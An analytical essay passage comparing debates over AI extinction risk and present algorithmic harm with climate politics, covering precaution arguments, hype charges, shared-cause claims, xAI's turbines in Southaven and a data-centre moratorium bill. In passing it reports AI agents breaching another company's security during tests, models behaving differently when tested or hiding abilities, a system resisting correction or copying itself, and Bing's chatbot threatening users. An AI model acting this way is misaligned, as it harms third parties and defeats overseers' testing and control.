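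Even so, the Breakthrough Journal's explanation is less reassuring than its writers suggest. Bengio and his co-authors list training that rewards the wrong behaviour as one cause of misalignment, and a misaligned agent doesn't need volition to be dangerous. The two writers also compare such tests to test flights, which push an aircraft to its limits so that engineers can find its faults. But these agents damaged the security of another company, which had not agreed to take part.

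People who dismissed the danger because they believed software only does what people tell it to do now have good reason to reconsider, but those who doubted that misbehaving software could kill everyone have less reason to do so.

### How likely a danger has to be

The philosopher Huw Price thinks that sceptics have the burden of proof the wrong way round. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms already follow this rule. They examine many people who turn out to be healthy, because sending home one patient with a heart attack would be much worse.

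Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail, but their managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers thought the real risk was about 1 in 100. Price suggests commercial aviation as a very rough safety standard for a technology that might kill everyone. He estimates that about one flight in 10 million has a serious accident. A 1 in 10 million chance that 8 billion people die still amounts to 800 expected deaths.

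Price objects that *Nature*, in its 2023 editorial against talk of an AI doomsday, dismissed the concerns of leading scientists as "fearmongering" without the expertise to show that they were wrong. He doesn't claim that an AI catastrophe is likely. He had led a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, so he wasn't a neutral observer, but his rule doesn't depend on who states it.

In the Noema magazine article *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, computer scientists Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, one of whom is a vice-president at Google, reject using this kind of reasoning to set priorities. They compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God, however unlikely his existence, because they risk eternal damnation if they don't. If a loss is infinite, any probability above zero makes it outweigh everything else. Governments don't reason this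 way about asteroids. They spend relatively little on them because a large strike is so unlikely.

Price answers that the probabilities researchers give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". But these are the same expert opinions that nobody can check, so his answer will persuade only people who already give them some weight. His argument still works against confident sceptics. Someone who thinks the danger is probably imaginary has to be extremely sure of that to put its probability below Price's threshold, and few people can justify being that sure when experts disagree this much.

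Richards and his co-authors expect plenty of warning. They say an AI system could not do without humans until machines ran the whole economy, from mines to chip factories, which would take a long time. Each step would be a "checkpoint" at which people could intervene. This is a good reason to doubt that extinction is close. But a checkpoint helps only if people notice it and act. Models that behave differently in tests make checkpoints harder to notice. The climate record gives little reason to expect action, because governments have watched carbon dioxide rise for decades.

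Richards and his co-authors disagree with Price less than it first appears. Price's rule shows that a danger deserves attention, not that it should come first. They support some research on extinction and object only to making it a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A government could follow both views by funding a modest research programme on AI control and spending much more on known problems. That wouldn't satisfy someone who accepts odds as high as Ord's.

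The Breakthrough Journal writers reject extinction as the standard for judging the danger. They cite a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which ruled out extinction in a nuclear war caused by AI because there aren't enough usable warheads. Such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people, perhaps billions. They conclude that researchers should concentrate on plausible catastrophes, most of which involve people misusing AI. Climate justice writers reject the same standard when longtermists apply it to warming, although they share little else with the Breakthrough Institute.

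### Who gains from the warnings

Fossil fuel companies had an obvious reason to play down the danger of their product. Geoffrey Supran and colleagues showed in 2023 that Exxon's own scientists had been projecting global warming accurately since the late 1970s, while the company publicly stressed how uncertain the science was. AI executives, by contrast, publicly say that their product might kill everyone. Bregman's comparison is awkward because the companies most like the oil industry are among those warning of the danger.

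People usually trust an admission that hurts the speaker. A coal company, for example, gains nothing by saying that coal kills. But when an AI company says its product could overpower humanity, it is also telling investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful, so the warning may hurt the company less than it seems to.

Critics on the left and right draw opposite conclusions from this. David Sacks, a Trump adviser quoted in *The Nation*, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when companies bend rules to their own advantage, here by persuading politicians to adopt rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. On the left, Richard Seymour treats the warnings as corporate hype. *Nature*'s editorial argued that the image of an all-powerful machine attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating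 the industry.

In Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022), the philosopher Wendell Wallach and his colleague Anja Kaspersen imagined a billionaire whose technology does harm now and might wipe out humanity later. To keep governments from regulating the present harm, the billionaire pays thinkers who worry about the distant future. Wallach and Kaspersen noted that much of the money for research on extinction by AI came from billionaires who were also funding AI development, while researchers studying harmful products already in use struggled to get funding.

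Sacks fears that the warnings will bring regulation, whereas Kaspersen and Wallach fear that the warnings will prevent it. A company could want both strict rules for future systems, which would burden its smaller rivals, and no rules for the products it sells today. Testing this would require looking at which laws a company supports and opposes. An executive who talks about extinction while lobbying against a law on biased hiring software would fit the charge well, but one who supports rules for both future systems and current products would not.

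The history of the warnings counts against the idea that AI companies invented them. As Prospect notes, Bostrom published *Superintelligence* before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and the physicist Stephen Hawking was giving similar warnings. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the danger. None of them needed the fear to sell AI products. Companies can still exploit an idea they didn't invent, so this history shows only that some people hold the fear sincerely.

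A company is more convincing about a risk when it gives up money than when it only issues warnings. In spring 2026, Anthropic decided not to sell a model called Mythos to the public because the model could find and exploit serious weaknesses in the software behind power grids and water systems. The company gave access only to a small group of people defending such systems. Bregman points out that no regulator had forced Anthropic to restrict access.

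This is real evidence of sincerity, but Anthropic acted on a danger that testers had already measured, so the decision reveals little of what its leaders believe about extinction. It is also unclear what the decision cost, since by Bregman's own figures the company's annualised revenue rose from $30 billion in April to $45 billion in May. The Breakthrough Journal mentions a suspicion that even calls for a slowdown may be self-interested, because a slowdown would let companies spend less on a race that nobody can win.

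Exxon's critics could prove their case because internal documents contradicted the company's public statements. To prove that the AI warnings are hype, critics would need similar evidence that executives privately think their products are harmless. Sacks, Seymour, Kaspersen and Wallach instead argue from motive. The available evidence about private views suggests the opposite, since employees such as Coxon and Hubinger say their colleagues do fear the technology.

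Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, think this argument overlooks the possibility that the warnings are sincere but wrong. They observe that people seem to assume anyone raising the alarm is a genius, and to disagree only about whether the genius is good or evil.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the safety camp that governments prepare badly for disasters. In 2019, an international panel warned of a disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1–2 per person per year in most countries. Governments mostly ignored such advice before COVID-19 and have since funded only a fraction of what is needed. Narayanan and Kapoor also take seriously the possibility of swarms of AI agents bringing down much of the internet. They say the agents' attacks that summer received far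 less coverage than Coxon's prediction of extinction, though they give no count of the articles. If they are right, the press paid more attention to the danger that had weaker evidence.

The third possibility fits the evidence better than the charge of hype, and it changes how much weight to give insiders' views. Engineers at AI companies know more than outsiders about how their models behave, but not about how governments, armies or ordinary people would respond to a dangerous one. Many also joined because they already expected AI to transform the world, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who started with different views. Exxon's scientists were insiders too, but they were forecasting temperatures, which anyone could later measure.

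## Whether present harm and future catastrophe have one cause

Exxon's scientists could forecast temperatures decades ahead because warming closely tracks the total carbon dioxide people have released. That total also connects present and future harm. A tonne that a coal plant released in 1980 adds slightly to the heat people suffer today, and most of that warming would remain if the worst forecasts came true. Someone who wants to protect Bangladesh from floods and someone who fears a global collapse in 2150 can both ask for the plant to close.

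If biased software and a future loss of control over AI had one cause, as present and future climate harms do, the two AI camps could copy much of the climate campaigners' approach. If the causes are separate, a joint campaign would be a deal between groups with different problems, and each camp would have to check that it was benefiting.

The shared-cause claim also holds that one measure can reduce both harms. Climate policy shows that this doesn't simply follow from a common source.

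### Coal, sea walls and sunlight

Coal produces about two-fifths of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, so closing coal plants reduces warming at its source. It also removes soot and sulphur from the air, which helps people nearby almost immediately. The climate responds much more slowly. The IPCC expects the difference between low and high emissions to take about 20 years to show clearly in global temperatures. Once net emissions reach zero, temperatures should roughly level off rather than fall. Because sulphur particles reflect sunlight, cleaner air also makes the planet slightly warmer at first.

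A sea wall protects the people behind it as soon as it is finished, but it has no effect on warming. People whose homes already flood need that protection no matter how fast emissions fall, yet governments took years to give adaptation a proper place beside mitigation.

Solar geoengineering would reflect some sunlight back into space, for instance by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo did this naturally and cooled the planet by about half a degree for a year or so. Geoengineering might therefore reduce both today's heat and the chance of extreme warming. But it would not remove any carbon dioxide, so the oceans would keep getting more acidic. Rainfall could also shift, and if the spraying suddenly stopped, the postponed warming would arrive within a decade or two.

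Closing coal plants, building a sea wall and geoengineering all address climate change, but only closing coal plants removes part of its cause. A sea wall helps only present victims, while geoengineering could help both present and future people. So even if AI's harms shared a cause, one would still have to check how each proposed measure affects each harm.

### Brauner and Chan's claim

Brauner and Chan (2023), two researchers who had helped write the 2023 statement on extinction and collect signatures for it, made the best-known argument that AI's present harms and extinction risk have a shared cause. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an essay for TIME, they answered critics who said that the statement distracted from present harm. They wrote that the two problems "share a common core" and named two root causes.

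Brauner and Chan think one cause of both present harm and possible future catastrophe is that nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably do what their designers intend. Their example is software that an American health system used to decide which patients should get extra care. The designers wanted it to find the sickest patients, but it predicted medical costs as a stand-in for need. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the software underestimated how ill they were. Brauner and Chan think a far more capable system that pursued the wrong goal could displace humanity.

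The other root cause is competition combined with weak accountability. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which then threatened and insulted users, and the Dutch tax authority automated its fraud checks for efficiency. On this view, the same pressures will lead companies to skimp on safety tests and give AI systems control of more and more of the economy.

They compare this with climate change, which requires people to deal with air pollution and current disasters while also preventing worse ones. But the comparison has a weakness, because harms with a common source can still need separate remedies. Soot and carbon dioxide come out of the same chimney, yet a power company can fit a filter that catches the soot but not the carbon dioxide.

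Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who discovered the bias in the hospital software, worked with the developer on a version that predicted a mix of health and cost, which removed more than 80% of the bias. They could do this because the software could not resist the change. People who fear a loss of control worry about a system that would anticipate a correction and try to prevent it.

Weak accountability explains more of the present harm than poor engineering does. Better engineering alone would not have stopped the British police chiefs from returning to a facial recognition setting they knew was biased, or the officers who reportedly used Lavender in Gaza, but someone with authority over them might have.

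However, weak accountability is a very general cause, which also explains unsafe cars and poisoned rivers. Climate campaigners have a specific thing to reduce, carbon dioxide. Making powerful institutions answer for what they do would give the AI camps a general aim, but they would still have to work out which institutions, and for what.

Brauner and Chan propose four measures: public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits of AI companies, human control over critical decisions, and more money for research on safety and social effects. They concede that work on present harm "sometimes differs" from work on extinction. They are therefore arguing for cooperation where the two overlap, which is a more modest case than the phrase "common core" suggests.

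### How present harm could lead to catastrophe

Present harm and catastrophe could also be connected if one helped cause the other. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) borrow Ord's term "risk factor" for something that may not itself end humanity but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or weakens people's ability to respond to one. A war between great powers is the usual example.

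They argue that AI systems already in use can be risk factors, and trace several routes:

- Social media algorithms promote false and angry posts, which make it harder for the public to cooperate against a pandemic or climate change.
- An arms race in AI between states raises the risk of nuclear war, and encourages developers to cut corners on safety.
- Surveillance could help a repressive government to stay in power permanently. On Ord's wider definition, that would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived.
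- Training AI models uses energy and so adds to warming.

Some of these routes matter much more than others. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite an estimate that training a single language model released 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide, less than a hundred-millionth of what the world emits in a year, though today's models use far more energy. They don't estimate how much any route raises the risk. By Ord's odds, raising the risk from unaligned AI by a tenth would add 1 in 100 to the total risk, while doing the same for pandemics would add only 1 in 300. For a reader who accepts those odds, the race between developers is probably the most worrying route.

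None of their routes starts with a wrongly refused loan or benefit. Their case that people who fear extinction should care about disinformation and surveillance is good, but it leaves out the discrimination at the centre of AI ethics.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A *decisive* catastrophe is abrupt, as when a superintelligent system takes over. An *accumulative* one begins with many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

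Her illustration is set in 2040, when fake images and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use household devices to attack power grids, small laboratories use AI to design pathogens, and governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these problems would destroy civilisation alone, but each makes the others harder to manage. For example, a public that trusts no source of information will respond badly to an epidemic.

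Kasirzadeh compares this with greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together can change the climate irreversibly. On this comparison, present harm is part of the future catastrophe, and both AI camps would have a reason to work on manipulation and surveillance now. Vredenburgh uses the distinction in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* to argue that debates about AI safety consider too few of the ways a catastrophe could happen.

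But carbon dioxide accumulates because nature removes it slowly, whereas societies sometimes repair the harm that AI does. The Dutch government promised to compensate its victims, and companies corrected much of the bias that *Gender Shades* had measured. An accumulative catastrophe requires damage to build up faster than people repair it. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries and leaves open where the threshold for collapse might lie. Climate scientists can measure the concentration of carbon dioxide, but nobody has a comparable way to measure how fragile a society has become.

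She also notes that not every social harm threatens civilisation, so her argument adds no reason to protect victims whose suffering has no wider consequences. The Dutch parents would deserve compensation even if the scandal had strengthened Dutch democracy. An AI ethics researcher who defended the parents by warning of collapse would make the same mistake as a climate campaigner who defends Bangladesh only by predicting extinction.

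### The case for separate causes

Geoffrey Hinton told CNN in 2023 that his fears about AI "are different" from Timnit Gebru's, as Kasirzadeh reports. A good argument for treating them as different is that either problem could exist without the other.

Solving one problem could leave the other in place. If engineers learned to build AI systems that always obey their owners, a landlord could still order one to reject Black tenants, and a government could order one to track a minority. Perfect control would make the discrimination and surveillance more effective. And if engineers removed every unfair difference in how a very capable system treats groups, it could still deceive its developers and copy itself to other computers.

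The people responsible are also different. Only a few companies can train the most capable models, so someone who fears a loss of control can concentrate on those companies. Discrimination can happen wherever a council, bank or police force uses software to make decisions about people, often with programs that a small firm could write. A law that applied only to the largest AI developers would not have covered the Dutch tax authority.

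The consequences of mistakes also differ. A court can overturn a mistaken refusal of benefits, though late and imperfectly, and officials can learn from the case. Anti-discrimination law also mostly acts after someone has complained. People who fear an AI takeover don't expect a second chance, so they want proof of safety before anyone builds the system.

This argument defeats the strong claim that solving one problem would solve the other, but not the weaker claim that some measures could help with both. Public bodies with the legal power to inspect AI systems and stop their use could help against both kinds of AI harm, even if the causes differ. Whether a particular measure creates such a power has to be judged case by case.

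### Five measures compared

| Measure | Present algorithmic harm | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination audits | Strong help, if someone must act on the results | Almost none |
| Developer liability | Some help, mainly where the developer is at fault and the victim can prove it | Some help, by making carelessness expensive. No company could pay for a global catastrophe |
| Independent testing of frontier models | Some help with chatbots, little with older software for welfare or policing | Strong help, if a failed test stops the release and the model behaves normally when tested |
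| Pause on the largest training runs | Little. Existing systems stay in use | Buys time, if rivals also stop and researchers use the time well |
| Limits on data centres | Little for bias, though they can reduce local pollution | May slow the growth of computing power, unless companies build elsewhere |

Discrimination audits in AI policy are like sea walls in climate policy. The audits protect particular people from a harm that is already happening, and people need them whatever happens to the most powerful models. A training pause, by contrast, would do almost nothing for someone whose local council already uses a biased program.

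Brauner and Chan called both kinds of testing "auditing", which makes the overlap look larger than it is. An auditor who compares error rates for Black and white women won't find out whether a model hides its abilities. The two kinds of testing require different expertise and often involve different systems. But both auditors need the same legal right to examine a company's models and records, and a law could grant it to both.

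Liability is the AI measure most like closing a coal plant, which reduces both present and future harm, because it makes carelessness less profitable for developers. OpenAI would have a stronger reason to contain its agents if it had to pay for all the damage from incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, and the maker of a hiring program would have more reason to check for bias if it had to pay rejected applicants. But the Dutch authority used its own model, so developer liability would help people like those parents only if it also covered institutions that build software for themselves.

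The table leaves out the closest AI equivalent to solar geoengineering, the filters that companies add to their products to block abusive or dangerous answers. These filters can reduce both present abuse and some catastrophic risks, but they don't change the underlying model, so the protection ends when a company switches them off, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face break-in.

### The turbines at Southaven

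AI and climate change most obviously share a cause in data centres. Training and running AI models takes enormous amounts of electricity, much of it from gas. In *AI Is Going to Kill Everyone You Love. The Surprise Is How*, Nolan (2025) argues that the lethal danger of AI is heat, not hostile machines. She describes a Meta data centre in Louisiana that will use 2.3 gigawatts, twice what New Orleans uses on its hottest days. To supply it, a utility is building three gas plants that are meant to run for 30 years.

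The best-documented dispute concerns two data centres that Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, has built on the border of Tennessee and Mississippi. xAI opened Colossus 1 in South Memphis, a mostly Black area, in June 2024. International Business Times Australia's *xAI's Memphis Data Center Sparks Outrage Over Unpermitted Gas Turbines* reports that the company ran as many as 35 gas turbines there without air permits. It removed the unpermitted turbines after lawyers for the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), a civil rights organisation, threatened to sue.

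The company then did much the same for Colossus 2. The computers are in Memphis, but the turbines are a short distance away in Southaven, Mississippi. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026) gives the figures from the lawsuit that the NAACP filed on 14 April 2026. By then the site had at least 27 turbines, with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts. The lawsuit estimates that they could emit the following each year:

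- about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog
- 580 tons of carbon monoxide
- 180 tons of fine particles
- 19 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer

No court has ruled on whether these estimates are right, and the number of turbines has since grown. By July the company was running 59 without permits, separate from the 41 permanent turbines Mississippi approved in March. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026) cites the NAACP's lawyers, whose higher estimate of more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde probably covers more of the turbines. Nicholas Mailloux, an air quality researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, said roughly half the plant would rank among the country's 25 worst gas plants for nitrogen oxides.

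The people breathing this air were already at risk. The Asthma and Allergy Foundation of America named Memphis the country's "asthma capital" in 2024, and the American Lung Association gave the region an F for ozone the following year. Brookings, a Washington research institute, says residents near the Memphis site already faced an unusually high risk of cancer. These figures don't measure how many people the turbines have made ill. To find out, researchers would have to measure the pollution at people's homes and follow their health.

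The company argued that its turbines were "mobile" and needed no permit because they stood on trailers. Judge Debra Brown rejected that argument on 30 October 2026 and let the case proceed. She had not yet decided whether to order the turbines shut off while the case continues. In August the company had said it would replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger, permitted power plant, which could take at least a year.

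The Justice Department had also tried to end the case. According to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*, the department told the court that the lawsuit threatened national security because American forces use a version of the company's AI model for "targeting" and "intelligence". On 19 October, Brown called those concerns irrelevant and refused to end the case. Whyte criticises using an emergency to excuse harm to people who had no say, and the government's argument is a recent example. It also supports Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, because the government gave military competition as its reason for overriding ordinary protections.

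Southaven therefore supports the shared-cause claim in one respect. The hurry to build more powerful AI led a company to install turbines without permits, and people in AI safety fear that the same hurry will lead companies to neglect safety tests. But the pollution comes from burning gas. If the company ran Colossus 2 entirely on solar power and batteries, the neighbours would breathe cleaner air, the climate would benefit, and the company could still train the same models.

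Local and global harm also differ in scale here. If 495 megawatts of gas turbines ran at full power all year and released half a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, a typical rate for simple turbines, they would emit a little over 2 million tonnes, or about 0.04% of American emissions from fossil fuels. A plant can seriously endanger its neighbours while adding only slightly to global warming, though hundreds of such plants would add a good deal. Nolan has good reason to say that new gas plants lock in emissions for decades, but data centres would have to grow enormously before they became the main cause of a climate catastrophe.

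### The data-centre moratorium

On 25 March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would ban companies from building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States until Congress passes laws that meet a long list of conditions. The bill covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", as well as sites that need more than 20 megawatts and have the dense or liquid-cooled equipment typical of AI.

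The bill's conditions respond to a wide range of complaints about AI. The federal government would have to approve AI products before their release to ensure they don't threaten civil rights or "the future of humanity". Workers would have to share in the profits. New data centres would not be allowed to raise electricity bills or worsen climate change, and affected communities could refuse them. The bill would also ban exports of AI chips for use in countries without comparable laws.

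The bill's opening section quotes Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will "wipe us out", along with the 2023 letter calling for a pause. NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production* reports that Sanders called AI "literally an existential threat to the existence of the human race" at the announcement. Ocasio-Cortez spoke of government surveillance, sexual deepfakes and electricity bills, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). On paper, the bill brings together the concerns of both AI camps and the climate movement.

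Many supporters of a national moratorium on AI data centres have narrower reasons. In June, the environmental group Food & Water Watch organised a letter to Congress calling for one, from more than 520 organisations, including Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth (*500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). The group's model letter for the public, *Congress*, asks for the moratorium bill because of water, energy bills, climate change and disrupted communities, but doesn't mention a loss of control or discrimination.

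Spotlight PA (2026), a Pennsylvania newsroom, counts more than 800 local groups opposing about 1,500 planned data centres, but describes these as separate fights. People attend the same meeting because of light pollution, greenhouse gases or existential fears about AI. Some organisations, however, have several of these concerns at once. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, which wants an 18-month pause, lists "existential AI misalignment" among its reasons.

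People who object to data centres may share a target but not an aim, and one way to tell is to ask what would persuade each of them to stop objecting. A household worried about its electricity bill might accept a data centre that paid for its own power. A climate campaigner might accept one that ran on new wind farms. Someone who fears a loss of control would object to both if the companies used them to train a more dangerous model, but might not mind a gas-powered site that only ran older models. An AI ethics researcher would want to know what the models were for.

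Companies could use these differences to divide the coalition. Trump had already invited technology firms to the White House in March to promise that they would generate their own power, as the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026) reports. If the firms kept that promise and electricity prices stopped rising, some of the bill's supporters would lose their reason to support it.

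Local victories also divide the coalition. By March, more than 100 communities had passed their own moratoriums. A town that keeps out a data centre has solved its own problem, but the company can build in the next county, and the risk from its models remains the same. xAI's move from Memphis to turbines across the state line shows how easily the pollution can move too. Only a national ban would help much with the risk of losing control of AI, and even that would leave companies free to train better models in the data centres they already have. The bill's export ban is meant to stop them from building abroad.

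Some people who fear advanced AI are doubtful for these reasons. Masley, a blogger in the effective altruism movement who has often criticised exaggerated claims about data centres, thinks the backlash could get more people to think seriously about AI but probably won't make it safer by itself. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* points out that some opponents of the industry regard extinction warnings as industry hype, while some people in AI safety think campaigners greatly exaggerate how much water data centres use. The newsletter agrees about the water. Allies who think each other's main arguments are false will find it hard to agree on a compromise.

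The left is divided too. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) describes farmers, suburban homeowners and teenagers at zoning meetings as the start of a working-class movement against technology billionaires. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026), published the same month, calls a moratorium on construction a tempting shortcut that won't give the public control over how AI develops. Both articles favor public control and disagree only about whether stopping construction would help to win it.

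Public control is the aim the bill's supporters are most likely to share. Sanders objects to "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" deciding the future of humanity, and a resident of Southaven can object to the same people making decisions that affect the air she breathes. Many supporters could agree that companies should need government permission but disagree about when it should be granted. Agreeing that permission is needed is enough for a campaign to stop construction, but the laws that would end the moratorium also require agreement on when to grant it.

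The priorities may already be shifting. When Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June, the summary in her office's press release, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), replaced "the future of humanity" with "long-term economic and social stability". One changed phrase is slight evidence, and she still spoke of "existential harm", but the change suggests that humanity's future is the easiest reason to drop. One of the nine cosponsors was Steve Cohen, whose district includes Memphis.

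Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, after a campaign in which data centres were a major issue. On 17 November, several House Democrats called for the bill at an event Food & Water Watch hosted outside the Capitol. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) quotes Chellie Pingree of Maine on energy prices, the power grid, and dirty air and water. It also quotes Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, who warned that the White House was "asleep at the switch when it comes to AI".

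The bill still has little chance of becoming law soon. Most lawmakers in both parties had rejected a moratorium in March, and Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, said it would help give China the lead in AI. Supporters will have to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January, and Trump could veto it. A smaller part of the bill, which would make the Energy Department publish quarterly figures on each data centre's energy, water, emissions and jobs, might have better prospects. Brookings says researchers currently lack this information. Residents of Southaven could use the figures in court, and people in AI safety could use them to see where computing power is growing.

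## How climate politics came to address present and future harm together

The moratorium bill combines demands about present and future harm in one text. Climate diplomats took 23 years to do something comparable. In 1992 governments signed the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, which aimed mainly to limit emissions and so protect people decades later. The Paris Agreement of 2015 has separate articles on mitigation, adaptation, and loss and damage, which is the climate harm that the first two have not prevented. Exposed countries won these additions one at a time, against resistance from rich governments and, at first, from many environmentalists.

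### The resistance to adaptation

Al Gore wrote in *Earth in the Balance* (1992) that believing people could adapt to almost anything was "a kind of laziness". Many environmentalists agreed, fearing that if governments planned sea walls and drought-resistant crops, voters would decide that warming was manageable and lose interest in cutting emissions. This was the reverse of the distraction claim about AI, because these environmentalists worried that helping people who faced harm soon would draw attention away from the more distant future.

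In 2007 Roger Pielke, who would later dispute *Climate Endgame*, and three co-authors attacked this attitude in *Lifting the taboo on adaptation*, a commentary in *Nature*. They pointed out that emission cuts act slowly and wouldn't change population growth or building on exposed coasts, which caused much of the growing damage from weather. In parts of the Philippines, the sea was rising by 1 to 3 millimetres a year, but groundwater pumping was sinking the land by several centimetres a year or more, so a government that considered only emissions would miss most of the flood risk.

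Psychologists have since tested whether talk of adaptation weakens support for mitigation. Rachel Howell, Stuart Capstick and Lorraine Whitmarsh (2016) gave each of 800 people in Britain one of four texts, which described either adaptation or mitigation as a job for either individuals or government. Overall, people who read about adaptation were no less favourable to mitigation than people who read about mitigation. Amanda Carrico and colleagues (2015) found no general loss of support in an American study, and Jan Urban and colleagues (2021) found none in four countries.

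These studies measured opinions just after people had read something, a weakness they share with Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on AI headlines. A finance ministry could still cut its adaptation budget to pay for mitigation, or the reverse. But the spending figures don't suggest that adaptation has deprived mitigation of money. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development counted $115.9 billion in climate finance from rich to developing countries in 2022, of which $32.4 billion was for adaptation and about twice as much for mitigation.

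In *The Future* (2013), Gore admitted that he should have supported both adaptation and emission cuts from the start, though he still thought he had been right to expect opponents of cuts to offer adaptation as a substitute. Governments had already agreed at the 2010 Cancún summit to give adaptation "the same priority as mitigation".

### The 1.5°C limit

Small island states had wanted both from the beginning. They formed an alliance in 1990, and a year later Vanuatu proposed on its behalf that industrialised countries pay into an insurance pool to compensate low-lying countries for rising seas. The 1992 climate convention did not create the pool.

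The islands had more success with a temperature limit. At the 2009 summit in Copenhagen, the large emitters settled on 2°C, while islanders and their supporters campaigned under the slogan "1.5 to stay alive". Two months before the summit, the president of the Maldives had held a cabinet meeting underwater to show what warming could do to his country. Negotiators kept 2°C in the Copenhagen text but promised to consider the stricter limit by 2015. Experts then reviewed the 2°C limit and concluded that it could not be considered safe.

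In Paris, Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, brought rich and poor countries together in a coalition for a stronger agreement. The final text commits governments to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. *The Machine That Heats the World It Promises to Save*, an opinion article in India Today NE, credits the lower figure to small island states and other vulnerable countries, and calls it a political and moral threshold rather than a scientific cliff edge. The IPCC later estimated that the world would lose 70–90% of its coral reefs at 1.5°C and more than 99% at 2°C. It also estimated that seas in 2100 would be about 10 centimetres lower at 1.5°C than at 2°C, exposing up to 10 million fewer people to the associated risks.

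The islanders who spoke of survival meant the survival of their own countries, not of the human species. But the same emissions also raise the risk of catastrophe elsewhere, so their demand protected people in other countries too.

### Separate articles in the Paris Agreement

Article 4 of the Paris Agreement requires every country to submit plans for mitigation, Article 7 sets a global goal on adaptation, and Article 8 recognises the importance of dealing with loss and damage. Because the articles are separate, countries did not have to agree on which of the three mattered most, and a government could not treat its new wind farms as an answer to another country's request for flood defences.

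The articles differ greatly in strength, however. Under Article 9, on finance, rich countries are to help pay for mitigation and adaptation and to aim for a balance between them, but the article doesn't mention loss and damage. The United States insisted on a sentence in the accompanying decision saying that Article 8 provides no basis for liability or compensation. Island states got their temperature limit and an article about their losses, but in that decision they gave up the claim Vanuatu had made in 1991.

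Governments were slow to build institutions for loss and damage. According to Hong's *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* (2026), written for the advocacy group Third World Network, they set up a committee-led body in Warsaw in 2013 and then a network for technical help, on which work began in 2019. They agreed to create a fund only in 2022. The Indian Express' *Nepal becomes first beneficiary of global funding for loss & damage* reports that the fund took more than a decade and a half of negotiations. It grew out of calls for the largest historical emitters to pay "climate reparations", according to AFP's *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide $20 million for Nepal* (2026), but contributions are voluntary.

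### Five reasons for concern

Since 2001, IPCC scientists have kept different harms in view by grouping the risks of warming under five "reasons for concern".

| Reason for concern | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unique and threatened systems | Ecosystems and ways of life with little room to adapt | Coral reefs, Arctic Indigenous communities |
| Extreme weather events | Harm from heatwaves, heavy rain, drought and storms | Deaths in a heatwave |
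| Distribution of impacts | Harm that falls much harder on some groups than on others | Failing harvests in poor tropical countries |
| Global aggregate impacts | Worldwide totals | Economic damage, number of species lost |
| Large-scale singular events | Abrupt or irreversible changes to the planet | Collapse of an ice sheet |

For each reason, experts use published research to judge how the risk grows with temperature. They show the result as a column that changes colour from white (no detectable risk) through yellow and red to purple (very high risk). In the IPCC's 2022 assessment, the risk from unequal impacts became high somewhere between 1.5 and 2°C of warming, and the risk from large-scale singular events between about 1.5 and 2.5°C.

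The scientists never add the five columns into one score. This matters most for poor people, whose losses can barely change a worldwide total. A farmer who loses everything she owns may add only a few hundred dollars to global economic damage, but her loss still counts fully in the third column. Readers who worry mostly about her and those who worry mostly about Antarctica can both find reasons in the diagram to want less warming.

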